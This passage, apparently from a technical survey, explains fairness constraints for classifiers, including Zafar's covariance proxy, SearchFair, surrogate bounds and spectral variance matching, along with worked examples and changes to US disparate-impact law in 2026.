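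$$L_i(\theta)\le(1+\gamma_i)\,L_i(\theta^*)\quad\text{for every person } i$$

Setting $\gamma_i=0$ keeps person *i*'s probability of a favourable decision at or above its original level only if that person has the label +1, though Zafar and colleagues state the guarantee without this condition. For an applicant labelled unsuitable, a lower loss means a lower score, so the same limit prevents the score from rising but not from falling. An applicant whom the original classifier accepted despite a negative label could therefore be rejected.

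In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues protect people more directly, by requiring the score of each person they protect to stay positive. This constraint works whatever the person's label and keeps the problem convex. On the artificial data with two features, limiting the covariance alone rotated the decision boundary. The individual limits both rotated and shifted it, so that everyone in group 1 who had a favourable decision kept it.

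The guarantee covers people in the training data. With a linear score, it also covers a new applicant whose features are a weighted average of the features of people it protects. Applicants outside that range can still lose an offer they would have had before.

### Who gains and who loses

Zafar and colleagues added individual limits because of a result on the Bank data, which describe 41,188 clients of a bank. The task is to predict which clients will subscribe to a term deposit, and the sensitive feature is age. Clients aged 25 to 60 have a lower selection rate than the other group, which combines younger and older clients. On these data, the first version of the method narrowed the disparity only by moving young and old clients out of the favourable class, because this reduced accuracy the least. That is little help to a bank that wants new subscribers, since it only removes prospects.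 On the Adult data, by contrast, the same method moved men out of the favourable class and women into it.

They then tested the reversed problem with logistic regression on both datasets, raising *γ* until the selection rates in training were equal. With a single limit on the total loss, men in the Adult data and young and old clients in the Bank data left the favourable class, while women and clients aged 25 to 60 joined it. The Bank result differs from the earlier one, although the original and reversed problems should give the same classifiers on the same data.

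With individual limits, nobody in the favoured group could lose a favourable decision. More people from both groups therefore received favourable decisions, and accuracy was lower than with the single limit at the same selection-rate ratio.

The hiring example helps explain why accuracy falls further when every man must kehis offer. The selection rates are 60% for men and 30% for women, and the company wants the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. If men can lose offers, rates of 50% and 40% are enough. The classifier can change its decisions about people near the boundary in both groups, where the original decision was little better than chance. If every man keeps his offer, the women's rate has to reach at least 48%. It usually has to go higher, because a classifier that does not use sex as an input will also accept men who resemble the newly accepted women. If the men's rate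 rises to 65%, the women's has to reach 52%. Each further offer goes to someone with a lower estimated chance of being suitable, so it reduces accuracy more than the last.

Individual limits also assume that favourable decisions are not scarce. A bank can write to more clients, but a company with 100 vacancies and 100 successful applicants cannot keep all 100 offers in place and also make new ones.

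### Where the legal reading breaks down

In the journal version, Zafar and colleagues repeat that the reversed problem "ensures compliance with the business necessity clause". The method does build the third step of a disparate-impact claim into training. But their conclusion assumes that the training loss captures the employer's interest, that the covariance captures the legal disparity, and that one type of classifier covers the full range of alternatives.

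Training loss can be a poor measure of what a business needs. Take a lender that earns $100 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $900 otherwise. Turning away ten good borrowers costs it $1,000, and lending to ten bad ones costs it $9,000, but each adds ten mistakes to the error count. The logistic loss also weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a 5% increase in training loss could cost the lender almost nothing or eliminate its profit.

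*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes a stronger case for this kind of calculation, using the employer's actual goal, such as sales or job performance. It points out that an algorithm can produce a series of rankings, one for each level of tolerated disparity, and predict the results of each. A court could then see how much sales or performance would fall if the disparity were reduced, and more easily tell a genuine business reason from a specious one. Solving the reversed problem for a series of *γ* values gives a similar curve, but it measures training loss instead of the employer's goal.

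The curve also does not show which point on it the employer should choose. If every profitable policy counts as a business necessity, *γ* should be zero, and the method leaves the original disparity in place. A narrower reading of necessity would require the employer to give up some accuracy, but no statute specifies how much.

The covariance also has a separate problem, which is that it depends on the size of the scores. Suppose the hiring company's only feature is whether an applicant has an unbroken career, and the recruiters judged 80% of applicants with an unbroken career suitable and 20% of those without. With *γ* = 0.1, the reversed problem cuts the covariance by more than half, but only by shrinking the scores. This uses up all the extra loss the employer allowed and changes no decisions, so the classifier still selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women, and its accuracy is still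 80%.

The remaining difficulty is that the reversed problem covers only some of the possible alternatives. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas discuss model multiplicity, the finding that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. The reversed problem searches only among classifiers of one type that use the given features. It also rejects any classifier whose loss is too high, even one that makes no more mistakes than the original. A plaintiff can propose alternatives outside this search, such as a decision tree, an additional test, a better definition of a good employee, or structured interviews in place of the algorithm.

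Widening the search to more kinds of classifier under the same limit on loss can lower the minimum covariance but never raise it. The method is therefore more useful for attacking a practice than for defending one. A plaintiff needs only one classifier, optimal or not, that serves the business equally well with less disparity. A minimum over linear classifiers does little to help an employer prove that no such alternative exists. Both sides also need to compare classifiers on records not used to train them, since a lower disparity in the training data may not carry over to new applicants.

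An employer could still use the method as evidence that it had looked for a less discriminatory algorithm. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black and colleagues propose requiring a firm that claims business necessity to show that it made a reasonable search. If the firm had found a less discriminatory algorithm and rejected it, that algorithm could become evidence against the firm, which would have to show why it needed the more discriminatory one. The plaintiff could still present an alternative that the firm had overlooked. The method is better suited to meeting this standard than to guaranteeing compliance, because a search can be reasonable without covering every possible rule.

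### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop enforcing it and to remove it from their regulations. The Justice Department issued a rule in December 2025 to end it, and the Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) that in July the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

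For employers, the most important change is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel sent to the EEOC in June 2026. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes. On this reading, a classifier that is any worse for the business is not a valid alternative, which rules out most of the reduction in disparity that a positive *γ* would allow. An equally accurate classifier with less disparity would still count if it served the business equally well.

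The opinion did not change the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Private claims and claims under state law also survive (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An applicant can therefore still sue over a classifier's unequal selection rates, though she can expect less help from federal agencies.

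Federal agencies have also moved to drop the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC drafted a proposal to withdraw the guidelines and sent it to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the commission had not yet issued one. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

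The constitutional argument remains unresolved. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) contains the abstract of a reply by law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson to the June opinion. They argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII.

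## When zero covariance leaves selection rates unequal

Limiting the boundary covariance limits the difference between two groups' mean scores. Job offers depend only on whether each score is above or below zero, so a few extreme scores can make the means equal even when the groups' selection rates differ widely. Suppose a classifier gives nine of ten men a score of 1 and the tenth a score of −9, and gives nine of ten women a score of −1 and the tenth a score of 9. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets the strictest limit an employer can set. Yet it selects 90% of the men and 10% of the women. With 100 people in each group and extreme scores of −99 and 99, the rates would be 99% and 1%, so zero covariance puts no useful limit on the gap in selection rates.

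The proxy can also reject a classifier that satisfies demographic parity, as in the earlier example with four applicants. The men scored 3 and −1 and the women 1 and −3, so each group had a selection rate of 50%, but the covariance was 0.5. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a similar pair of examples. One has a proxy of zero and a 25-point gap in selection rates, and the other has a proxy of 0.5 and no gap.

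If the score is independent of group, men's and women's scores have the same distribution. The covariance is then zero, and the selection rates are equal at every threshold, not just the threshold of zero.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, split the real gap into the surrogate's gap, which training controls, and a remainder, which it does not. The remainder is the difference between the groups' average replacement errors. For the covariance, a person's replacement error is 1 if selected or 0 if not, minus the score that stands in for that number. In the example with ten men and ten women, the nine selected men each have a score of 1, so their error is 0. The tenth man has a score of −9 instead of 0, an error of 9, so the men's average error is 0.9. The women's is 0.1. The difference of 0.8 is the whole 80-point gap,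 none of which the constraint controls.

Yao and colleagues attribute the gap in selection rates to people whose scores are far from the decision boundary, because replacing the yes-or-no decision with a surrogate score produces the largest errors for them. An unbounded surrogate also makes the constraint unstable, because one extreme score can shift a group's mean considerably.

The proxy can still work well. *Fair Mixed Effects Support Vector Machine* (Burgard and Pamplona, 2024) builds on the 2017 constraint, and in its small illustration, setting *c* = 0 moves the selection rates from about 36% and 64% to 50% and about 53%. How often the proxy fails in practice depends on how often real training produces lopsided scores.

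### How flexible classifiers satisfy the constraint

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found that a flexible enough classifier can easily have zero covariance and still have unequal selection rates. It can change the scores of a few chosen people a lot while leaving almost everyone else's alone. This can bring the difference in mean scores to zero with little effect on accuracy or selection rates.

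In the earlier example with five men and five women, changing one score is enough to make the covariance zero. The men's mean score was 0.8, the women's was −0.6, and the classifier selected four men and one woman. Raising the selected woman's score from 0.5 to 7.5 lifts the women's mean to 0.8. The covariance is then zero, but the selection rates are still 80% and 20%.

Little in training prevents this solution. The support vector machines in these experiments use the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the product of label and score, or zero if that is negative. If the recruiters found the woman suitable, her loss falls from 0.5 to 0 when her score reaches 1, and stays at 0 if her score rises further. Only regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier simple, limits her score.

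Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people from the Adult data, varying both the regularisation and the covariance limit. Tightening the limit reduced the selection-rate gap when regularisation was stronger, but had no visible effect when it was weak.

They also point to the intercept, a constant that a linear classifier adds to every score. Changing the intercept can change who gets an offer, but it doesn't change the covariance, as the earlier example of adding 1.5 to every score showed. On an artificial dataset of 600 points, shifting a constrained classifier's boundary changed its real gap but not its proxy value.

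The convex-concave surrogate from the 2016 work on error rates does not reliably fix this problem. Applied to demographic parity, it sets positive scores to zero and leaves negative scores unchanged. On the artificial data, it tracked the real gap more closely than the covariance did, but still not closely, and it makes training non-convex. It also fails to detect the gap in the opening example. Once positive scores are set to zero, the men have nine zeros and one −9, the women have nine scores of −1 and one zero, and both groups average −0.9.

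The main experiments used six datasets, and the classifiers did not use the sensitive feature when making decisions. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset, a Dutch census, the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, and records of American communities. The CelebA task was to predict from descriptions of a photograph whether the person was smiling, with sex as the sensitive feature. The communities task was to predict whether a community's violent crime was above average, and the sensitive feature was whether it had more white residents than average.

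Lohaus and colleagues set the covariance limit to zero and repeated each experiment ten times. The results below are for kernel machines with curved boundaries. Each entry gives the average selection-rate gap on test data, then the share of predictions that were wrong. SearchFair is Lohaus and colleagues' own method.

| Dataset | No constraint | Zero covariance | SearchFair | Same answer for everyone |
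|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21 points, 18% | 20 points, 18% | 1 point, 24% | 0 points, 24% |
| CelebA | 20 points, 15% | 17 points, 15% | 1 point, 17% | 0 points, 48% |
| Dutch census | 16 points, 19% | 13 points, 20% | 2 points, 23% | 0 points, 48% |
| COMPAS | 20 points, 32% | 12 points, 35% | 7 points, 40% | 0 points, 46% |
| Communities | 67 points, 14% | 45 points, 20% | 2 points, 32% | 0 points, 34% |
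| German credit | 5 points, 25% | 6 points, 25% | 5 points, 25% | 0 points, 29% |

On Adult, the covariance constraint cut the difference in mean scores on test data from 0.52 to 0.02 but narrowed the selection-rate gap by only one percentage point. On CelebA, the constrained classifier had a difference in mean scores of 0.02 and a selection-rate gap of 17 points, while SearchFair's classifier had a difference of 0.38 and a gap of 1 point. A tight covariance limit would have ruled out SearchFair's classifier, even though its selection rates were closer to equal.

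On COMPAS, the difference in mean scores was 0.24 on test data, although the limit in training was zero. Lohaus and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the classifier had adapted to chance patterns in the training data, which could happen even with a perfect surrogate.

With straight boundaries, the constraint did much better on most datasets. It left gaps in selection rates of 0 points on Adult and 3 points on both COMPAS and the Dutch census. But the gap was still 15 points on the communities data and 21 points on CelebA, where it was 25 without a constraint. The proxy is therefore more reliable with a simple classifier, but it can still leave large gaps.

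The experimental design somewhat disadvantaged the covariance method, because Lohaus and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation for accuracy alone, which can favour the flexible classifiers that evade the constraint. In a further test, they considered only settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and chose the one with the smallest gap. This made the covariance method about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, although it still failed on CelebA with a straight boundary. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the parity. That objection matters less to an employer who only wants equal selection rates than to someone comparing methods.

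### Searching for a gap of zero

SearchFair uses a surrogate to steer training but measures the real gap to decide when to stop. It trains a classifier *f* by minimising

$$L(f)+\lambda R(f)+\beta\,\Omega(f)$$

where *L* is the average loss, *R* is a convex surrogate for the signed gap, and *Ω* is the regularisation penalty, with a fixed weight *β*. The sign matters. If men have the higher selection rate at *λ* = 0, raising *λ* reduces their advantage, and raising it further can give women the higher rate. In between there should be a value at which the rates are equal.

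This argument works only if the gap changes continuously with *λ*, which Lohaus and colleagues prove under fairly mild conditions. The regularisation must make the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The objective then has a single minimum, and the distance between the solutions for two values of *λ* is at most a constant times the square root of the difference between those two values. The share of people who score exactly zero must also be negligible, so that a small change in the scores changes few decisions.

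The search itself is simple:

1. Train one classifier with *λ* = 0 and another with *λ* = 1, and check that they favour different groups.
2. Train a third with *λ* halfway between them and measure its selection rates.
3. Keep the half of the range in which the favoured group changes, and repeat.

Ten repetitions narrow the range of *λ* to about a thousandth of its original width. SearchFair then returns whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller gap.

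Under the 2017 method, an employer can train a series of classifiers with progressively lower limits on the covariance, but the series ends at zero. If the selection rates still differ by 20 points there, as they did on Adult, the employer has no lower limit to try. A signed penalty can continue past the point where the groups' mean scores are equal. In principle, the covariance itself could serve as *R*, since any convex surrogate works if it meets the conditions and the favoured group changes within the range.

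The continuity result applies to an infinite population. In a finite sample the gap changes in small steps, so the search reaches zero only approximately, and new applicants may differ from the sample. The result also does not guarantee accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair reduced the gap to 1 point mainly by predicting a low income for almost everyone, and its error rate was the same as that of a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone.

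### Bounds on the real gap

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the problem convex and still guarantee a limit on the real gap in selection rates. They start from *G*, the largest gap that any classifier could produce with the given features. A classifier reaches *G* by selecting everyone whose features make them more likely than average to belong to the favoured group. If *G* is below the employer's limit, no constraint is necessary. For example, if 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades and the classifier sees only grades, the gap cannot exceed 3 percentage points.

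Real data are rarely so harmless. Zhang and colleagues found a *G* of 97 points for Adult and 52 points for the Dutch census. For these cases they use two surrogates, one that is never below the 1-or-0 count and one that is never above it. Their experiments use the hinge versions, which for a score *s* are

$$\kappa(s)=\max(s+1,\,0),\qquad \delta(s)=\min(s,\,1)$$

Putting each of these in place of the count gives two estimates of the gap, $D_\kappa$ and $D_\delta$. In this calculation the gap is men's selection rate plus women's rejection rate, minus 1, so the surrogates apply to the men's scores and to the women's scores with the sign reversed. For the hinge versions, their theorem amounts to

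$$D_\delta+(1-G)\ \le\ \text{gap}\ \le\ D_\kappa-(1-G)$$

Limiting $D_\kappa$ from above and $D_\delta$ from below therefore limits the real gap on both sides, and both limits are convex constraints.

This guarantee cannot usefully limit both men's and women's advantage at once. For every score, *κ* is at least 1 higher than *δ*, so $D_\kappa$ is at least 2 higher than $D_\delta$. The bounds are therefore at least 2*G* apart, which is as wide as the range from −*G* to *G* that contains every classifier's gap. If they guarantee that men's advantage is at most 5 points, they put no useful limit on women's advantage. In the opening example, where *G* is 1, the bounds are −1 and 2.6, although no gap can exceed 1.

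Lohaus and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments. On their artificial data, no linear classifier satisfied both constraints for any tolerated gap up to 1.13, which exceeds the largest possible gap.

The two surrogates can still serve as proxies if the user chooses the limits by trial. Zhang and colleagues did this on Adult and the Dutch census and reached much smaller gaps than the covariance method did. They suggest that the covariance method's linear surrogate may be too inaccurate.

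### A tighter surrogate and its risks

A more direct remedy is to choose a function that looks more like the 1-or-0 count. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Kirtan Padh and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1:

$$t(s)=\tanh\big(c\,\max(0,s)\big)$$

Here *c* sets the steepness of the function and is unrelated to the covariance limit. The function counts every negative score as 0 and large positive scores as nearly 1. As *c* grows, it approaches the true count. Padh and colleagues chose *c* = 3 because steeper versions have gradients that are less useful for training.

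With *c* = 3, a score of 1 counts as 0.995 and a score of 9 as almost exactly 1. In the opening example, the surrogate puts the gap at 79.6 points, close to the true 80. It is less accurate near the boundary, where a selected applicant with a score of 0.1 counts as only 0.29. A classifier that gives many men small positive scores could therefore meet the constraint while selection rates stay unequal, though the error is now at most 1 per person.

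The surrogate is also not convex, and it is flat for negative scores, so the fairness term never directly raises a rejected woman's score. That term can lower the scores of selected men or raise those of women already selected. Any other change has to come from the loss or from weights that applicants share.

On Adult, the method reduced the gap from 19 to 9 points and raised the error rate from 17% to 18%. On COMPAS, it reduced the gap from 20 to 4 points and left the error rate at 32%. Padh and colleagues conclude that their surrogate loses less accuracy than earlier methods.

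The comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrogate, however. Their neural network balanced accuracy against parity, whereas the competing kernel machines and linear classifiers were trained for exact parity. They also took the competitors' results from Lohaus and colleagues, and did not always use the same kind of boundary. For the covariance method, their Adult figures match the curved boundary and their COMPAS figures match the straight one. On COMPAS, the straight boundary had a gap of 3 points and an error rate of 42%, while the curved boundary had a gap of 12 points and an error rate of 35%.

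A surrogate can also overfit the training data. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that limits close to the exact count tend to produce classifiers that score many people near zero. A tiny change in the data can then move these people across the boundary, so selection rates that were equal in training become unequal on new data. The covariance does not encourage near-zero scores in the same way, because it depends on the size of a score as well as its sign. But it also tends to push classifiers towards zero weights, where everyone gets the same decision. With an adjustment to counter the near-zero scores, the tighter relaxation in *Fair and Accurate Regression* still did better on new data than the covariance-type proxies.

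### Matching variances as well as means

The methods so far try to equalise selection rates at one threshold. In *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, Olfat and Aswani (2017) aim for similar rates at every threshold, because they are concerned that someone could discriminate by choosing the threshold strategically after training. A lender might also move its threshold for ordinary reasons, such as having less money to lend.

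Write *w* for the weights and *t* for a constant added to every score, so that changing *t* moves the threshold. Their requirement is

$$\big|P(w^Tx+t>0\mid z=1)-P(w^Tx+t>0\mid z=0)\big|\le\Delta\quad\text{for every } t$$

The smallest Δ that satisfies this is the worst-threshold gap, which also measures how much the score reveals about group membership. If Δ is zero, guessing someone's group from whether their score passes a threshold works no better than guessing at random.

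Enforcing this requirement directly is impractical. Olfat and Aswani tried counting the selected people at a list of thresholds, using a yes-or-no variable for each person at each threshold. The solvers were far too slow on all but very small datasets.

They then derive a linear constraint equivalent to the one in the 2017 method:

$$-d\le(\bar x_+-\bar x_-)^Tw\le d$$

where $\bar x_+$ and $\bar x_-$ are the average features of the two groups. The derivation is not a good justification for it. It sets *d* to a positive number times Δ − 1, which is negative for any Δ below 1, and no weights can satisfy the constraint if *d* is negative. In practice they treat *d* as a setting to vary. Their other interpretation is sounder, namely that the constraint makes the two groups' mean scores similar. The threshold *t* cancels out of the difference in means, so the insensitivity to the intercept that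 Lohaus and colleagues criticise is what one would want from a constraint meant to hold at every threshold.

Equal mean scores do not guarantee equal selection rates, even when the scores in both groups follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Suppose both groups have a mean score of zero, but the women's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 1 for the men. At a threshold of zero, the classifier selects half of each group, but at a threshold of 2, it selects 2% of the men and 16% of the women.

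Olfat and Aswani therefore also limit the difference in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the groups' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies within a group and how the features vary together. The variance of the scores is $w^T\Sigma_+w$ in one group and $w^T\Sigma_-w$ in the other, so the new constraint is

$$-s\le w^T(\Sigma_+-\Sigma_-)w\le s$$

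This constraint is usually not convex. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, the first with a variance of 4 among men and 1 among women, and the second with a variance of 1 among men and 4 among women. The difference in score variance is then $3w_1^2-3w_2^2$. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy the constraint because they make this difference zero, but their average, (1, 0), makes it 3 and violates the constraint.

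### The spectral algorithm

To deal with this, the algorithm separates the directions in which one group varies more from those in which the other does. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. For Σ₊ − Σ₋, each eigenvalue is the difference between the groups' variances along its eigenvector, which is positive if the first group varies more and negative if the second does.

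Putting the positive eigenvalues in one matrix, *U*₊, and the negative ones with their signs reversed in another, *U*₋, gives

$$w^T(\Sigma_+-\Sigma_-)w=w^TU_+w-w^TU_-w$$

Both terms on the right are convex before the subtraction. In the example with two features, they are $3w_1^2$ and $3w_2^2$. The minus sign makes the subtracted term concave, which makes the whole expression nonconvex.

Like the solver for equal error rates, the algorithm replaces the concave part with its tangent at the current weights. If the current value of $w_2$ is 1, the tangent to $3w_2^2$ is $6w_2-3$. At $w_2=1.2$ the tangent gives 4.2 instead of the true 4.32, so it is accurate only for small steps. The tangent never rises above the curve, so subtracting it never understates the difference in variance. A classifier that meets the simplified limit therefore also meets the real one.

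With these pieces, training proceeds as follows:

1. Train a support vector machine with only the limit on the difference in means, and call its weights $w_0$.
2. Compute Σ₊ − Σ₋ and split it into *U*₊ and *U*₋.
3. Replace the concave parts with their tangents at the current weights $w_k$ and solve the resulting convex problem to get $w_{k+1}$.
4. Repeat step 3 until the weights settle.

The problem in step 3 is

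$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_i u_i+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2+\mu r\\ \text{subject to}\quad & y_i(w^Tx_i+b)\ge1-u_i,\quad u_i\ge0,\\ & -d\le(\bar x_+-\bar x_-)^Tw\le d,\\ & w^TU_+w-w_k^TU_-w_k-2w_k^TU_-(w-w_k)\le r,\\ & w^TU_-w-w_k^TU_+w_k-2w_k^TU_+(w-w_k)\le r\end{aligned}$$

The $u_i$ are the hinge losses and *b* is the intercept. The last two lines limit the difference in variance in each direction. The algorithm penalizes this limit, *r*, with weight *μ* and optimizes it during training rather than fixing it in advance, so a solution always exists. At *μ* = 0 the result is the mean-matching classifier.

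One could also use Σ₊ and Σ₋ as the two convex parts, but Olfat and Aswani prefer the eigenvalue split because it gives better approximations. In the two-feature example, a step from $w_k$ that changes the weights by $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a tangent error of $3a_2^2$ with the eigenvalue split and $a_1^2+4a_2^2$ with Σ₋.

The steps converge to a local minimum, by a general theorem for procedures of this kind, but that minimum may not be the best solution. Olfat and Aswani also tried a convex relaxation of the whole problem, using semidefinite programming, but it did not consistently change fairness or accuracy. The iterative algorithm also works for curved boundaries if matrices of similarities between people replace the features.

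Like the covariance limit, the variance constraint is easier to satisfy when the weights are smaller: halving the weights cuts the difference in variance to a quarter. The worst-threshold gap does not depend on the scale of the weights, so it is the better measure for judging the results.

### The experiments on wine and credit

The first test used 200 artificial points whose labels and groups had a correlation of 0.45. Olfat and Aswani gave one group's features an unusual spread, which is the situation their method addresses. With an ordinary support vector machine and with mean matching alone, the two groups' score distributions differed visibly. With the spectral method, the distributions were almost identical, and the scores still separated the two labels.

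Neither of the two real datasets uses a typical protected characteristic as its sensitive feature. One describes 6,497 wines by properties such as acidity and alcohol content. The task is to predict whether professional tasters rated a wine 6 or higher out of 10, and the groups are white and red wines. The other describes 1,000 German loan applicants, grouped by whether they rent or own their homes, and the task is to predict default. Wine colour can still show whether the algorithm works. A lender may have good reasons to consider home ownership. The German data also record sex, which Lohaus and colleagues later used.

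Olfat and Aswani trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%, repeating this five times and averaging the results. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than one with a negative label. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. They compared the AUC with the worst-threshold gap for eight values of *d* between 0 and 0.1 and several values of *μ*.

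Both constrained methods had smaller worst-threshold gaps than the ordinary support vector machine, and the spectral method could reduce them further than mean matching could. A small *μ* often improved both parity and AUC, while a large one improved parity but lowered AUC. Changing the settings affected the gap more than the AUC.

This supports little beyond the idea that matching variances adds something. Olfat and Aswani compare their method with just one other fair classifier, and they show the results only as curves, without tables or measures of uncertainty. They fix the regularisation at the value that gave the ordinary support vector machine its best AUC, so the tests do not show how the methods compare when each has its own best setting. And since the AUC covers all thresholds, a high value does not show how many decisions would be right at the threshold a lender uses.

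### When equal means and variances are enough

A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and variance, so if the scores in both groups are Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the selection rates are equal at every threshold. Linear scores are exactly Gaussian if the features within each group are jointly Gaussian. They are often approximately Gaussian if they sum many loosely related features, none of which dominates.

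A small mismatch between the groups' score distributions then has little effect on selection rates. If the variances are equal and the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the selection rates differ by at most about 4 percentage points at any threshold.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. In the opening example, the men's nine scores of 1 and one of −9 have a variance of 9, as do the women's nine scores of −1 and one of 9. The means also match, so the classifier satisfies the spectral constraints exactly while selecting 90% of the men and 10% of the women. The two distributions have long tails in opposite directions. A constraint on the average cubed score would detect this difference, since the average is −72 for the men and 72 for the women. But adding constraints on higher powers makes the optimisation harder, and any fixed number of them still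 fails to distinguish some distributions.

Matching the groups' means and standard deviations gives some protection when the cutoff is far above the mean, whatever the shape of the distributions. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of a group can score *k* standard deviations or more above its mean. If the cutoff is two standard deviations above the mean, neither selection rate can exceed 20%, so the gap cannot exceed 20 points. That limit still allows an employer to select 15% of men and no women, and near the mean the inequality offers almost no protection.

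The Gaussian assumption is doubtful for the German credit data because many features are categorical. A score that depends heavily on one yes-or-no feature tends to form two clusters, with few people in between. Olfat and Aswani leave constraints on further moments and theoretical guarantees of fairness to future work.

### Matching whole distributions

Later methods compare the full distributions of scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls independence between score and group "strong demographic parity", because it gives equal selection rates at every threshold. It measures departures from independence with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses a version based on squared distances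 and states that strong parity holds exactly when the distance is zero.

This measure detects the difference between the groups in the opening example. Turning the men's scores into the women's means moving the −9 to −1, eight of the 1s to −1 and the last 1 to 9. The total movement is 32, or 3.2 per person, although the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance.

For scores between 0 and 1, the simple Wasserstein distance also equals the selection-rate gap averaged over all thresholds in that range. The gap at the threshold in use can therefore be large even when the distance is small. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the distance is 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 selects all the men and none of the women. Olfat and Aswani's measure, the largest gap at any threshold, is 100 percentage points here, so it is safer for someone who does not yet know the threshold.

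*AdapFair* (2024) uses the Wasserstein distance to adjust data before they reach a classifier. It addresses data that change over time, where a threshold that equalises selection rates on one dataset may not do so on the next. Strong parity helps when the threshold changes, but if the relation between features and groups changes, the groups' score distributions can separate again and need a new adjustment.

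An employer that will use only one threshold may not want strong parity. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and −1 for men and 1 and −3 for women, the selection rates are equal at a threshold of zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 2. Matching the distributions would change a classifier that already satisfies demographic parity and could make it less accurate.

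## The most accurate classifier that parity allows

Almost every method so far has lost accuracy while narrowing the selection-rate gap. Part of that loss comes from the method, since a surrogate can rule out good classifiers and a linear score may fit the data badly. The rest would remain however well an employer trained the classifier. To measure this remaining loss, theorists assume they know the true probability of a positive label for every combination of features. They call the most accurate rule given these probabilities the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they compare it with the most accurate rule that also keeps the gap within a limit. The difference in accuracy between the two is the smallest loss possible for any classifier that uses those features and meets the limit.

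Let *η* be an applicant's probability of being suitable, given everything the classifier may use. An offer is correct with probability *η* and a rejection with probability 1 − *η*, so making an offer instead of a rejection adds 2*η* − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Without a limit on the gap, the most accurate rule makes an offer to everyone with *η* above ½. Rejecting someone with *η* = 0.9 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.8, but rejecting someone with *η* = 0.51 lowers it by only 0.02.

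### One cut-off for each group

If the classifier may use sex, the best rule under demographic parity has a separate cut-off for each group, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017).

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate, *r*, for men and women. If a rule rejects one man and selects another who is less likely to be suitable, swapping the two decisions improves accuracy and leaves the men's rate unchanged. For any given *r*, the most accurate rule therefore selects the share *r* of each group most likely to be suitable, so each group has its own cut-off probability. Raising *r* adds people with lower probabilities than those already selected, so the benefit keeps shrinking and exactly one *r* is best. At that *r*, a slight increase doesn't change accuracy, which means that the average of the two cut-offs,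 weighted by group size, is ½.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues study a different decision, whether to detain a defendant before trial, where one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. They value a rule by the violent crime it prevents minus *c* times the number of people it detains, where *c* is the amount of violent crime that detaining one person must prevent to be justified. The best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose risk is at least *c*. Maximizing accuracy is the special case *c* = ½.

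A single cut-off can give unequal selection rates even if both groups are equally suitable on average. Suppose men's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and women's between 0.25 and 0.75, so that both average 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 selects 30% of the men and 10% of the women, because the women's probabilities are less spread out.

Feldman and colleagues' older "repair" method can turn each person's value into a percentile within their own group, so that one cut-off on the percentiles selects the same share of each group. The proof also shows, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, that this gives the best rule only if one repairs the probabilities rather than the individual features.

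Separate cut-offs are disparate treatment in the technical sense, since a man and a woman with the same probability can get different decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress that the single cut-off satisfies a different idea of equality, which is holding everyone to the same standard.

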